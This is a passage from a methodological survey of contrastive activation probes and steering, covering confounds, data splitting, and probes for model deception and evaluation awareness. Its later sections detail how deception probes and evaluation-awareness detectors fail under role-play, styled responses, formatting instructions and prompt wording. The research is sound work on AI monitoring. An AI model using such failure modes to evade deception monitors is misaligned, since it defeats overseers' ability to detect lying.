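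Schouten and Bloem's method is more useful for diagnosing problems with the pairs than for fixing them. It assigns a strength to each direction it finds, and if the pairs differ in only one respect, one direction should be clearly stronger than the rest. On the datasets where CCS gave different results from different starting points, several directions had similar strengths. Their method always returns the same answer, but on those datasets it was usually no more accurate than a good run of CCS.

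Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on more realistic distractions. For school maths problems, they stated in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods predicted political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness.

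Unequal numbers of correct and incorrect claims cause another problem. If every claim in the training set is correct, the text ending in "Yes" is always the true one, so normalising the two groups separately should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA got worse on maths solutions when every solution was correct. But they did as well as before, or better, when every solution was incorrect, which this explanation doesn't predict.

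The imbalance matters for detecting rare harm. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods rank safe computer commands above malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples are safe. No label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B version. They also tried cluster normalisation on some of their datasets and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

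Generated pairs usually come with labels, because the researcher asked for a positive and a negative example. When pairs are labeled, CCS offers little that difference-in-means or logistic regression doesn't. CCS is mainly useful for questions that neither people nor the generator can answer reliably, but on those questions a researcher would have trouble noticing if it had found a feature other than the intended one.

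### Keeping partners together when splitting the data

If researchers assign texts to the training and test sets individually, many pairs are split between the two sets, and the test score can fall below chance.

Suppose that the concept leaves no trace in the activations, so both texts of pair $i$ have the same activation $s_i$, measured from the overall mean. When both are in the training set, $s_i$ cancels in the difference of means. When only the positive is there, $s_i/n$ remains in the direction, where $n$ is the number of training texts in each class. The negative is then in the test set, and its score includes

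$$\frac{s_i\cdot s_i}{n}=\frac{\lVert s_i\rVert^2}{n}>0.$$

The probe classifies the text as positive because it resembles its partner. Other divided pairs add terms of either sign, but these are small if the texts have little in common and the activations have many more dimensions than there are divided pairs. Logistic regression makes the same mistake when it memorises individual texts, which is easy when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

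If 80% of the texts are randomly assigned to training, about 80% of the test texts have their partner in the training set. A probe that memorises the partners' labels gets all of these wrong, because the paired texts have opposite labels. If it guesses on the rest, it is 10% accurate. If the partners are paraphrases with the same label, the same probe is 90% accurate without detecting the concept. Real effects are usually weaker, because the concept leaves some trace in the representations and the probe memorises incompletely. A dataset with both pairs and paraphrases may give a believable score because the two errors partly cancel.

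The problem also affects looser groups of examples. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set gets all five true ones but only three false ones. The probe may learn to associate India with truth and then misclassify the two statements left for the test, which are both false. The researcher can prevent such errors by assigning each source to either the training set or the test set before splitting it into examples. In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves as the test set in turn, each pair should stay within one fifth.

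### Paired and unpaired concepts in PoolBench

A direct test of pairing would build both paired and unpaired negatives for the same concepts. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes close but uses different concepts for each kind. It compares 19 ways of pooling activations over tokens in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven of its 17 concepts have negatives made by rewriting the positives, for instance by removing words that express doubt. The other ten use separate texts. For academic tone, for example, the positives are scientific abstracts and the negatives are Reddit posts.

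All six concepts with an average AUROC above 0.90 are unpaired, and all five that Agarwal describes as near chance are paired. Some probes may score well on unpaired data because they detect the source, since telling an abstract from a Reddit post doesn't require a representation of academic tone. But the paired concepts are also harder to detect. Most depend on a few words in a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, while most of the easy ones affect the whole passage. The other two paired concepts, frustration and conditional statements, score between 0.70 and 0.90, as do four of the unpaired ones, so pairing doesn't always bring the score down to chance.

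Agarwal also compared ways of computing a direction. Difference-in-means averaged 0.737, principal components of the differences 0.706, and a method that rescales each pair's difference 0.591. These averages include the ten concepts without natural partners, so they are not a fair test of methods that depend on good pairs.

Difficulty doesn't explain the lowest scores. Causation averages 0.39, and expressions of doubt, contrast and legal formality average about 0.41. With 700 texts per class, random guessing would nearly always score within about 0.03 of 0.5. If the models didn't represent these concepts clearly at the chosen layer, which is Agarwal's explanation, the scores would be near 0.5 rather than well below it.

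Splitting pairs across cross-validation folds could produce this pattern. Agarwal reports that a small neural network, which can memorise more than a linear probe, scored up to 0.18 lower on the five hardest concepts. That fits the explanation, although the preprint also reports that the network did better on two of the five in some models. Repeating the test with both members of each pair in the same fold would show whether the scores return to 0.5 or rise above it.

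## Confounds: what else differs between the two sides

Pairing cancels whatever two texts share, so the remaining danger is a property that one side has more often than the other. Suppose the concept is sarcasm, and the researcher's sarcastic texts contain an emoji more often than her sincere ones do. A share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives have one. Sarcasm shifts the activation by a vector $c$, an emoji shifts it by $u$, and the two shifts add. If $\mu_0$ is the mean activation of sincere texts without an emoji, then

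$$\mu^{+}=\mu_0+c+pu,\qquad \mu^{-}=\mu_0+qu,\qquad \mu^{+}-\mu^{-}=c+(p-q)u.$$

If $|c|=1$, $|u|=3$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, with $c$ and $u$ at right angles, the emoji contributes a vector of length $(p-q)|u|=0.4\times 3=1.2$. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{1^2+1.2^2}\approx 1.56$. Its cosine is $1/1.56\approx 0.64$ with sarcasm and $1.2/1.56\approx 0.77$ with the emoji, so the "sarcasm direction" is closer to the emoji vector than to the sarcasm vector.

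The effect on rankings is worse than the cosine suggests, because the length of $u$ counts twice, once in the direction and once in the text being scored. Apart from the $\mu_0$ term, which is the same for every text, a sarcastic text without an emoji scores $|c|^2$ and a sincere text with one scores $(p-q)|u|^2$.

| $p-q$ | Cosine with sarcasm | Sarcastic text, no emoji | Sincere text with emoji |
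|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 9 |

An imbalance of just over 11 percentage points is enough to put the sincere text first, even though the cosine is still about 0.95.

A test set from the same collection will not expose the problem. If the texts vary in no other way, the direction with $p-q=0.4$ has an AUROC of 0.95 on new texts with the same shares of emojis. The AUROC drops to 0.75 if half the texts on each side have an emoji, and to 0 if only the sincere texts have one.

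### Why trained probes also follow the larger difference

Logistic regression could ignore the emoji, because sarcasm predicts the label perfectly and the emoji does not. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why it often doesn't. Training usually penalizes the squared length of the weight vector. If one property moves the activations five times as far as another, the probe can get the same change in score with a fifth of the weight, and so a twenty-fifth of the penalty. When a linear probe can separate the data perfectly, ordinary gradient descent also favors short weight vectors, even without an explicit penalty.

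One illustration used 1,000 artificial examples of 2,000 numbers each. One number followed the label closely. A second was five times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. Logistic regression relied heavily on the second number and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It then did badly on new examples in which the second number no longer predicted the label.

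### Which properties win

The damage from a confound depends on how far it moves the activations compared with how far the concept moves them. A feature-strength study from August 2026 measured this for 37 properties by training classifiers on pairs of properties that always occurred together. For one pair, the two classes were Spanish code and English prose, so a classifier could learn either the language or the presence of code. The author then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to find out which it had learned.

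Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, each combining two properties, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each property separately. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics. The author could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs and trained on each in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests. The main probe used activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged over the passage.

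A single strength score for each property, similar to a chess rating, predicted most of the results. Scores fitted on all pairs but one correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 96.5% of the time with probes and 92.4% of the time with fine-tuning of the whole model.

For probes, a property's strength closely tracked how far it moved the mean activation. The formula for the confounded direction gives a reason to expect this. When two properties coincide perfectly, $p=1$ and $q=0$, so the direction is $c+u$. If the shifts $c$ and $u$ are at right angles, a text with only the first property scores $|c|^2$ and a text with only the second scores $|u|^2$, so the property with the larger shift raises the score more.

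The strongest properties included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A researcher who wants a probe for lying therefore has to worry about almost any other difference between her two sets. More blatant examples hardly help. Making the losing property more intense, for instance by filling a passage with absurd falsehoods, moved the probe's log-odds towards it by only 0.22 on average. Clear contests between properties had margins of 5 to 20, and only one of 663 had a different winner as a result.

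AI tools did most of the work in the study, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The author's biggest worry is the data generation, which was only spot-checked. The general pattern deserves more trust than the exact order of the properties, because simple algebra predicts the pattern and the probe ranking was nearly the same in four other models.

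### A test detector that responds to layout

Layout is a likely confound in research on evaluation awareness. Researchers often take evaluation prompts from benchmarks, where questions follow a fixed template or list lettered options, and deployment prompts from chat logs, where people type whatever they like. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their direction classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. It also classified benchmark-like maths questions from real users as tests.

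Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design, which includes every combination of the two properties. The table shows the share of prompts in each of the four groups that two probes classified as evaluations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form chat messages, the usual contrast. The second was trained on all four groups.

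| Context and layout | Source | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | Exam and maths questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark layout | DeepSeek-V3's rewrites of the ShareGPT messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

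To make the last group, DeepSeek-V3 sorted the chat messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The first probe classified almost all of these as evaluations, but almost none of the messages that were rewritten only to sound academic, so it was responding to layout rather than formality.

Some of the rewrites contained an answer, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field, although the instructions for multiple-choice questions forbade solutions. With these answers in place, the first probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, compared with 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The probe uses the activation at the last token, so a likely reason is that a prompt ending in an answer doesn't end the way a benchmark question does. This generator error had partly hidden the confound,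 and without the audit the first probe would have looked much better than it was.

### Did the second probe learn the context?

The first probe's failure is good evidence that it relies on layout, because the rewrites keep the content of messages it classified as deployment. The second probe's success is much weaker evidence that it detects evaluation.

Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe could score just as well by detecting the source of the text. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random fifth of the same four groups, so detecting the source would work as well in the test as in training. If the split put a chat message in one set and its rewrite, which has the same label, in the other, that could also have inflated the score.

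The MuTual result makes this explanation more plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, as an approximate stand-in for a conversational evaluation. A single line contains little to suggest a test, yet the second probe classified every such line in the test set as an evaluation. It classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both are real collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Nguyen and colleagues' direction, in a larger model, had classified between 37 and 100% of the prompts in four deception datasets as test-like. Harmful requests may look like ordinary misuse, but a probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT and the other training sources would also have no basis for classifying them as evaluations.

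A stricter experiment would test the probe on sources not used in training. If the probe still separated benchmark questions from chat messages in both layouts, source recognition would be a much less likely explanation.

The labels are also open to dispute, because a chat message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models classify prompts from Devbunova's dataset, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on chat transcripts. It classified nearly all prompts with a benchmark layout as evaluations, including the rewritten chat messages.

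The first probe therefore agrees with the model's answers on those rewrites. That is a mistake if the researcher wants to know where a prompt came from. But if she wants to know whether the model takes a prompt for a test, the first probe may be more accurate than the second, even though it would score worse against the dataset's labels.

### Crossing and matching the data

In a crossed dataset with four groups of equal size, $p=q=0.5$ and the confound drops out of the formula. The groups don't have to be equal if the researcher averages their means instead of pooling the texts. Let the subscript 1 stand for texts with an emoji and 0 for texts without. Then

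$$w=\tfrac12\left[\left(\mu^{+}_1-\mu^{-}_1\right)+\left(\mu^{+}_0-\mu^{-}_0\right)\right]=c,$$

however many texts each group contains.

Crossing requires her to know the confound and to have texts with every combination of properties. A generator can usually supply them, but each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups, so ten properties make 1,024. Choosing each property at random for every text, with the same odds on both sides, is more practical. This leaves small chance imbalances, and she can use the earlier table to estimate how much a given imbalance would matter.

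Some combinations of properties may be impossible to produce, leaving only three of the four groups to train on. In the feature-strength study, the author added a third group to the usual two and labelled it by the weaker property. The classifier then labelled the missing fourth group correctly for 69% of the pairs of properties. Most failures occurred when the two properties differed greatly in strength, and they were largely confined to safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the author added only a few counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

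*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) attributes failures of some earlier truth probes to a correlation between telling the truth and complying with instructions. Its own probe, trained on examples where instructions conflict with the truth, had a perfect AUROC on three datasets designed to expose confounds, so these counterexamples seem to have worked.

Matching selects texts so that a measured property has the same distribution on both sides. Devbunova matched on length because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages a median of 113. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled as many chat messages as questions from each range, which left 1,076 texts on each side.

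To match texts, a researcher has to know which property to measure, but she doesn't need to write anything. Matching equalises only that property, so the first probe could still use layout. The selection can also introduce new differences. Chat messages as long as a benchmark question are unusual, and may contain more pasted documents or code than ordinary messages. Devbunova matched only the two groups in the original contrast, so the MuTual lines remained shorter and the second probe could have used length to identify them.

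### Removing a direction afterwards

If the texts already exist and she can't add more, the researcher can try to remove the confound from the direction instead. Let $\hat u$ be the confound's direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of $w$ that lies along it gives

$$w'=w-(w\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

In the sarcasm example this leaves exactly $c$, because $c$ and $u$ are at right angles.

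She needs an estimate of $\hat u$, which normally requires texts with and without the confound. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers how a model reasons about a question, but its steering vectors also contain information about the question itself, such as the branch of maths or the difficulty. In place of $\hat u$, it uses the main directions of variation in the activations from the questions alone, and subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along them. It assumes that the intended effect hardly overlaps with these directions, since subtracting any overlap would weaken the signal.

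If $c$ and $u$ have cosine $s$, removing $\hat u$ from $c$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of the length of $c$. That fraction is 95% for a cosine of 0.3 and 44% for a cosine of 0.9.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a case of heavy overlap in a speech model. Steering towards anger often produced happy speech, and the paper looked for an axis shared by its four emotion directions. At one layer, three of the four had cosines between 0.89 and 0.94 with this axis. Removing the axis completely reduced the measured rate of angry speech to 0.016, lower than without any steering. Removing half of it raised the rate of angry speech from 0.184 to 0.288 and cut the rate of happy speech from 0.334 to 0.162. The axis apparently contained part of what makes speech sound angry, so it was not purely a confound.

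### Contrastive covariance steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces contrastive covariance steering, which removes confounds without labels for them. The researcher supplies texts for the target concept and for several others. Properties such as topic vary in the texts for every concept, while the target concept should stand out mainly in its own texts. This difference determines which parts of a direction the method keeps.

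The researcher first averages the mean activations of all the concepts and subtracts the result from every activation. The target's mean, measured from this common centre, is the unfiltered direction $\delta$. For any vector $a$ of length 1, she then calculates

$$g(a)=\underset{\text{target}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,(a\cdot\tilde h)^2-r\;\underset{\text{others}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,(a\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

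where $\tilde h$ is an activation measured from the centre and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. She finds the $k$ mutually perpendicular vectors with the largest total $g$, which takes a single standard matrix calculation. The part of $\delta$ that lies along these vectors is the steering direction. The calculation discards the rest, and this is the projection step.

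The sarcasm example shows why this works. Suppose there are many other concepts, and half of the texts for each have an emoji. The centre then lies midway between texts with and without an emoji, so on the emoji axis texts with one have the value $+1.5$ and texts without one have $-1.5$. On the sarcasm axis, sarcastic texts have the value 1 and all others 0. If 90% of the sarcastic texts have an emoji, their mean is $\delta=(1,\,1.2)$, and its cosine with the sarcasm axis is 0.64, as before.

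The imbalance changes the mean on the emoji axis but not the mean square, because $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ both have the square 2.25. The target and the other concepts therefore vary equally along this axis, and

$$g(a)=a_1^2+2.4\,a_1a_2+2.25\,(1-r)\,a_2^2.$$

The middle term appears because sarcasm and emojis still occur together in the target's texts. With $k=1$ and $r=1$, the best vector has a cosine of 0.83 with sarcasm. With $r=3$, the penalty on the emoji axis offsets most of the middle term's effect, and the cosine rises to 0.98.

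Xenos and colleagues tested the method on ten concepts from *AxBench*. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and made two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. A judge gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

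On the skewed data, the score of the unfiltered direction dropped from 0.565 to 0.306, while contrastive covariance steering scored 0.543. Removing the known topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave a score of 0.583. The unfiltered direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for the filtered direction, so the projection removed most of the planted confound.

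The difference between 0.306 and 0.543 somewhat overstates how much the projection protects against confounds, because the filtered direction also steers better when the topics are balanced. A fairer comparison is how much of its balanced-topic score each direction lost, which was 46% without the projection and 12% with it.

Xenos and colleagues also tested the projection on 50 concepts without planting a confound. The projection raised the unfiltered direction's score by 0.17 to 0.19 across three models. But they chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, and using the same values for all concepts lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.19, about as much as the projection had raised it. The evidence that the method removes a strong planted confound is therefore better than the evidence that it improves ordinary directions without tuning for each concept.

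The method also needs other concepts whose texts contain the confound. In a separate test, 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. If a property varies only in the target's texts, the calculation can't separate it from the concept and may keep it, as could happen if one generator wrote the texts for sarcasm and people wrote all the others. The generator mismatch in *AxBench* is less of a problem here, because subtracting the common centre largely cancels it.

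### What each remedy requires

Whitening, the method Holstege and colleagues recommend, requires the least knowledge. It transforms the activations so that the axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the probe is then trained as usual. A confound therefore no longer has more influence on the probe just because it is large. Whitening improved robustness on the standard benchmarks they tried, but with few texts it can magnify axes that contain only noise. They reduce this problem by estimating the variances more conservatively.

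| Remedy | What the researcher must know about the confound | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | What it is, and how to add it to a text or leave it out | Texts with all four combinations |
| Matching | What it is, and how to measure it | Enough texts on both sides with similar values |
| Removing its direction | What it is, and its direction in the activations | Little overlap between that direction and the concept |
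| Contrastive covariance steering | Nothing specific | Texts for other concepts in which the confound also varies |
| Whitening | Nothing specific | Some texts in which the confound and the label disagree, and enough texts to estimate the variances |

Whitening depends on the texts that break the correlation between the confound and the label. In the artificial example, the confound is the large second number, which disagrees with the label in 10% of cases. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the weights after whitening in very large datasets of this kind. With the example's values, the intended number contributes about 0.97 to the score and the confound about 0.02. As the share of exceptions approaches zero, the two contributions become equal.

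If there are no exceptions, the positives and negatives differ by $c+u$, and a researcher can't tell from the two sets how much of that sum belongs to each property. More texts of the same two kinds would not help. The researcher needs other data, such as texts for other concepts, a separate estimate of the confound's direction, or generated sarcastic texts without emojis and sincere texts with them.

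## How the wording of an instruction pair changes a probe

Researchers who study deception often use the same response on both sides of a contrastive pair. They insert a factual sentence into the model's context as its answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. These two instructions form an instruction pair. The researchers then train a probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The response is token-forced, whereas the model writes its own responses under the opposed system prompts for persona traits.

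Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probe of this kind in 2025, using instructions adapted from Zou and colleagues. It detected strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs above 0.96. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a version trained on 306 pairs. In one pair, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one text and a dishonest person in the other.

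### What the shared sentence controls

The response has the same topic, length and wording on both sides of the pair. The researcher also drops the last five tokens of each response and trains the probe on the rest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this keeps the probe from using the truth of the sentence. For example, a sentence might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest" makes it true or false.

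Both sides of a pair contain the same sentence, so a probe can't separate them by the sentence's truth alone. However, a true sentence complies with the honest instruction and violates the dishonest one, so a probe that read the whole sentence could learn to detect noncompliance. Dropping the last five tokens reduces this risk, but not for a sentence whose truth is already clear by then, such as "Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine." Including false sentences as well would balance compliance across the two sides, because a false sentence complies with the dishonest instruction. Accounts differ on whether the training data included false sentences. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes only true sentences, while Natarajan and colleagues describe both true and false ones.

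The instruction itself remains a possible confound because it precedes every token of the response and can affect all of their activations. A dishonest instruction may make the model prepare to deceive, but it also contains the word "dishonest" and asks for an unusual role. These properties always occur together in the training data, so the confound formula can't separate their contributions to the probe's direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained probes on a game in which a model reports a secret value honestly or falsely. The probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the inserted response stated no value and so contained no lie.

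*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B as the model played roles such as a flat-earther. The probe ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a role-play prompt. When both followed the role-play prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. It was 0.170 in another test, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would produce this result, so dropping the five tokens may not have been enough. But probes with quite different training data also scored far below chance on the formatting test, so the instruction pair isn't the only possible cause.

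The original probe by Zou and colleagues did much better in the shared role-play prompt, at 0.824. Its training data are nearly the same, except that its instruction uses "untruthful" instead of "dishonest". Its direction also comes from principal components instead of logistic regression, so this comparison can't show how much that word matters.

### 2,000 probes with different instructions

To test the effect of wording, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and tokens. They scored every probe on the same kind of validation set, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

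| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The small share for training facts is especially informative because one of the alternatives contained no facts and used only the activations at the tokens that format a conversation. The sentence apparently serves mostly as a place to measure the instruction's effect.

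The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They compared only three layers on Gemma, which limits how much the layer could matter. The instructions varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs, of which 16 target types of deception such as white lies, bluffs and concealment, and 7 are controls for behaviours such as joking and role-play. The other 34 express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in forms such as an identity, a role or a command repeated several times. If the pairs had been near-paraphrases, the choice of pair would probably have explained less of the variance.

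Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the instruction changes the intent while changing the facts changes only the content. The result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a probe that detected the wording of the instruction. An analysis of variance can't distinguish between the two explanations because it only shows which choice matters.

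### Choosing the best pair after the test

They then compared the probes on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC was 0.689 with the default instruction pair and 0.721 with the pair that did best on the validation data. Other pairs were written for specific types of deception, and choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound because they used the test labels to choose the pair. A researcher monitoring a new system would have to choose a pair before knowing which responses were deceptive. The highest of several noisy scores is also partly high by luck. If 16 pairs were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard error of 0.036, which is realistic for a dataset of about 200 responses, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 standard errors, or 0.06, too high. The real bias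 is probably smaller, because all the probes score the same responses and their errors are therefore partly correlated.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On one dataset, in which a model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, the score rose from 0.374 with the default pair to 0.697 with a pair about giving convenient answers. On another, in which the model tries to convince a user of a claim, the default pair already scored 0.984, and the best specific pair scored 0.985.

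Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the choice was stable by selecting the best pair on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching pair ranked among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default for 12. They take this as evidence that a researcher could reach the higher scores by choosing a pair in advance. The result supports choosing a pair to suit the expected deception, but it doesn't establish that a researcher would reach 0.797 on the ten original datasets. The model produced each type of synthetic deception because a prompt asked for it, so the instruction and the behaviour match unusually closely.

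### New styles, same instruction

A probe can also fail when the style of the responses changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, both with an instruction to answer honestly and with one to give false answers. The models wrote the responses themselves. A probe on the last token separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

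Kumar then asked for one of eight styles, such as pirate speech or sarcasm, in both instructions. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. In a second experiment, Kumar added responses in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives averages for those four unseen styles.

| Training data and test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
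|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Neutral wording, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Neutral wording plus four styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Adding styles helped by only about 0.06. Most of the 27B model's apparent recovery came before Kumar added any styles, when the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data entirely explain the larger model's fragility is therefore too strong. The choice of layer mattered more here. The neutral responses used to choose the original layer did not reveal the problem, because the probe there was nearly perfect on them.

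The added responses varied in style, but every styled prompt, in both training and testing, began with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer". A probe could therefore learn to recognise these commands in any style without learning anything about deception.

Another result suggests that Kumar's original probes track the instruction. Between 29 and 41% of the responses written under the instruction to give a false answer still contained the correct one. In the 4B model, the probe scored 0.999 on examples where the attempt to deceive had failed and 0.998 where it had succeeded. The scores for the 27B model were 0.998 and 1.000. Kumar sorted the responses by searching for the correct answer as a string, which misclassified some of them. But with scores this close to 1, the probe must have flagged nearly all of the correct answers as well. The probe might still be useful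 for detecting that a model has been instructed to deceive.

### Prompts as a random sample

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how wording affects probes for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text after each introduction was identical. For each pair and model, Noël computed a difference-in-means direction and scored it on 400 separate prompts from tests and ordinary use. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

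Earlier studies used this kind of score to measure whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reached opposite conclusions. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. The two correlations published earlier fall within this range. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. When one introduction in the pair described a supervised trial, changing the other from a private chat to an agent halfway through a task moved the correlation from −0.82 to 0.94.

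Correlations based on four models are usually noisy, so Noël fitted the trend for each pair separately on each half of the 400 prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the data. The trend therefore depends mainly on the choice of introductions, and much less on the choice of scoring prompts.

The directions depend on the introductions too. Two directions computed from the same pair of introductions on different texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all pairs, 39.9% to the test introduction and 31.5% to the introduction about ordinary use.

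These shares explain the average cosine. If a researcher draws two of the 36 pairs at random, they have the same test introduction one time in seven, and the same ordinary-use introduction equally often. The expected cosine is then

$$0.273+\tfrac17\,(0.399+0.315)=0.375 .$$

Two pairs with no introduction in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27. Averaging helps, because the common part stays while the others shrink. If the researcher averages six directions, using each introduction once, the common part accounts for about

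$$\frac{0.273}{0.273+(0.399+0.315+0.013)/6}\approx 69\%$$

of the squared length, compared with 27% for a single direction. All 36 combinations would raise this only to about 70%, so new introductions are more useful than new combinations of old ones.

Noël argues that researchers should treat prompts as a random sample. A researcher usually wants to make a general claim about prompts that announce a test, but the pair she wrote is one of many she could have used. The uncertainty in the result should therefore include the variation between prompts. Herbert Clark made the same argument about psychology in 1973, when experimenters often tested a few words and drew conclusions about language as a whole.

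Suppose she wants to compare models using $k$ prompt pairs and $n$ blocks of test items. Noël measures the reliability of the comparison with

$$R=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{pair}}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{\text{item}}}{n}+\dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}} .$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to general differences between models. $V_{\text{pair}}$ measures how much the differences between models change with the prompt pair, $V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much they change with the test items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation. A value of 1 means the scores reflect only general differences between models.

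In an invented example, the variance is 1 for the models, 4 for their interaction with prompt pairs, 0.3 for their interaction with items and 0 for the rest. One prompt pair and one block of items give a reliability of $1/5.3\approx0.19$. Using ten blocks raises it only to 0.20, whereas using ten prompt pairs raises it to 0.59. Similarly, in Noël's estimates the interaction with prompt pairs is 13.4 times as large as the interaction with items. Differences between the four models explained just 0.8% of the variance in scores, and the reliability with one prompt pair was 0.018. Adding items could raise it to at most 0.021, compared with 0.541 for adding prompt pairs.

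Noël recommends about nine prompt pairs to reach the conventional standard of 0.80, assuming that models differ as much as published scores suggest. The measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models were too small for any number of pairs to reach that standard with the same items. Based on the measured variances, the OLMo-2 models would need ten pairs.

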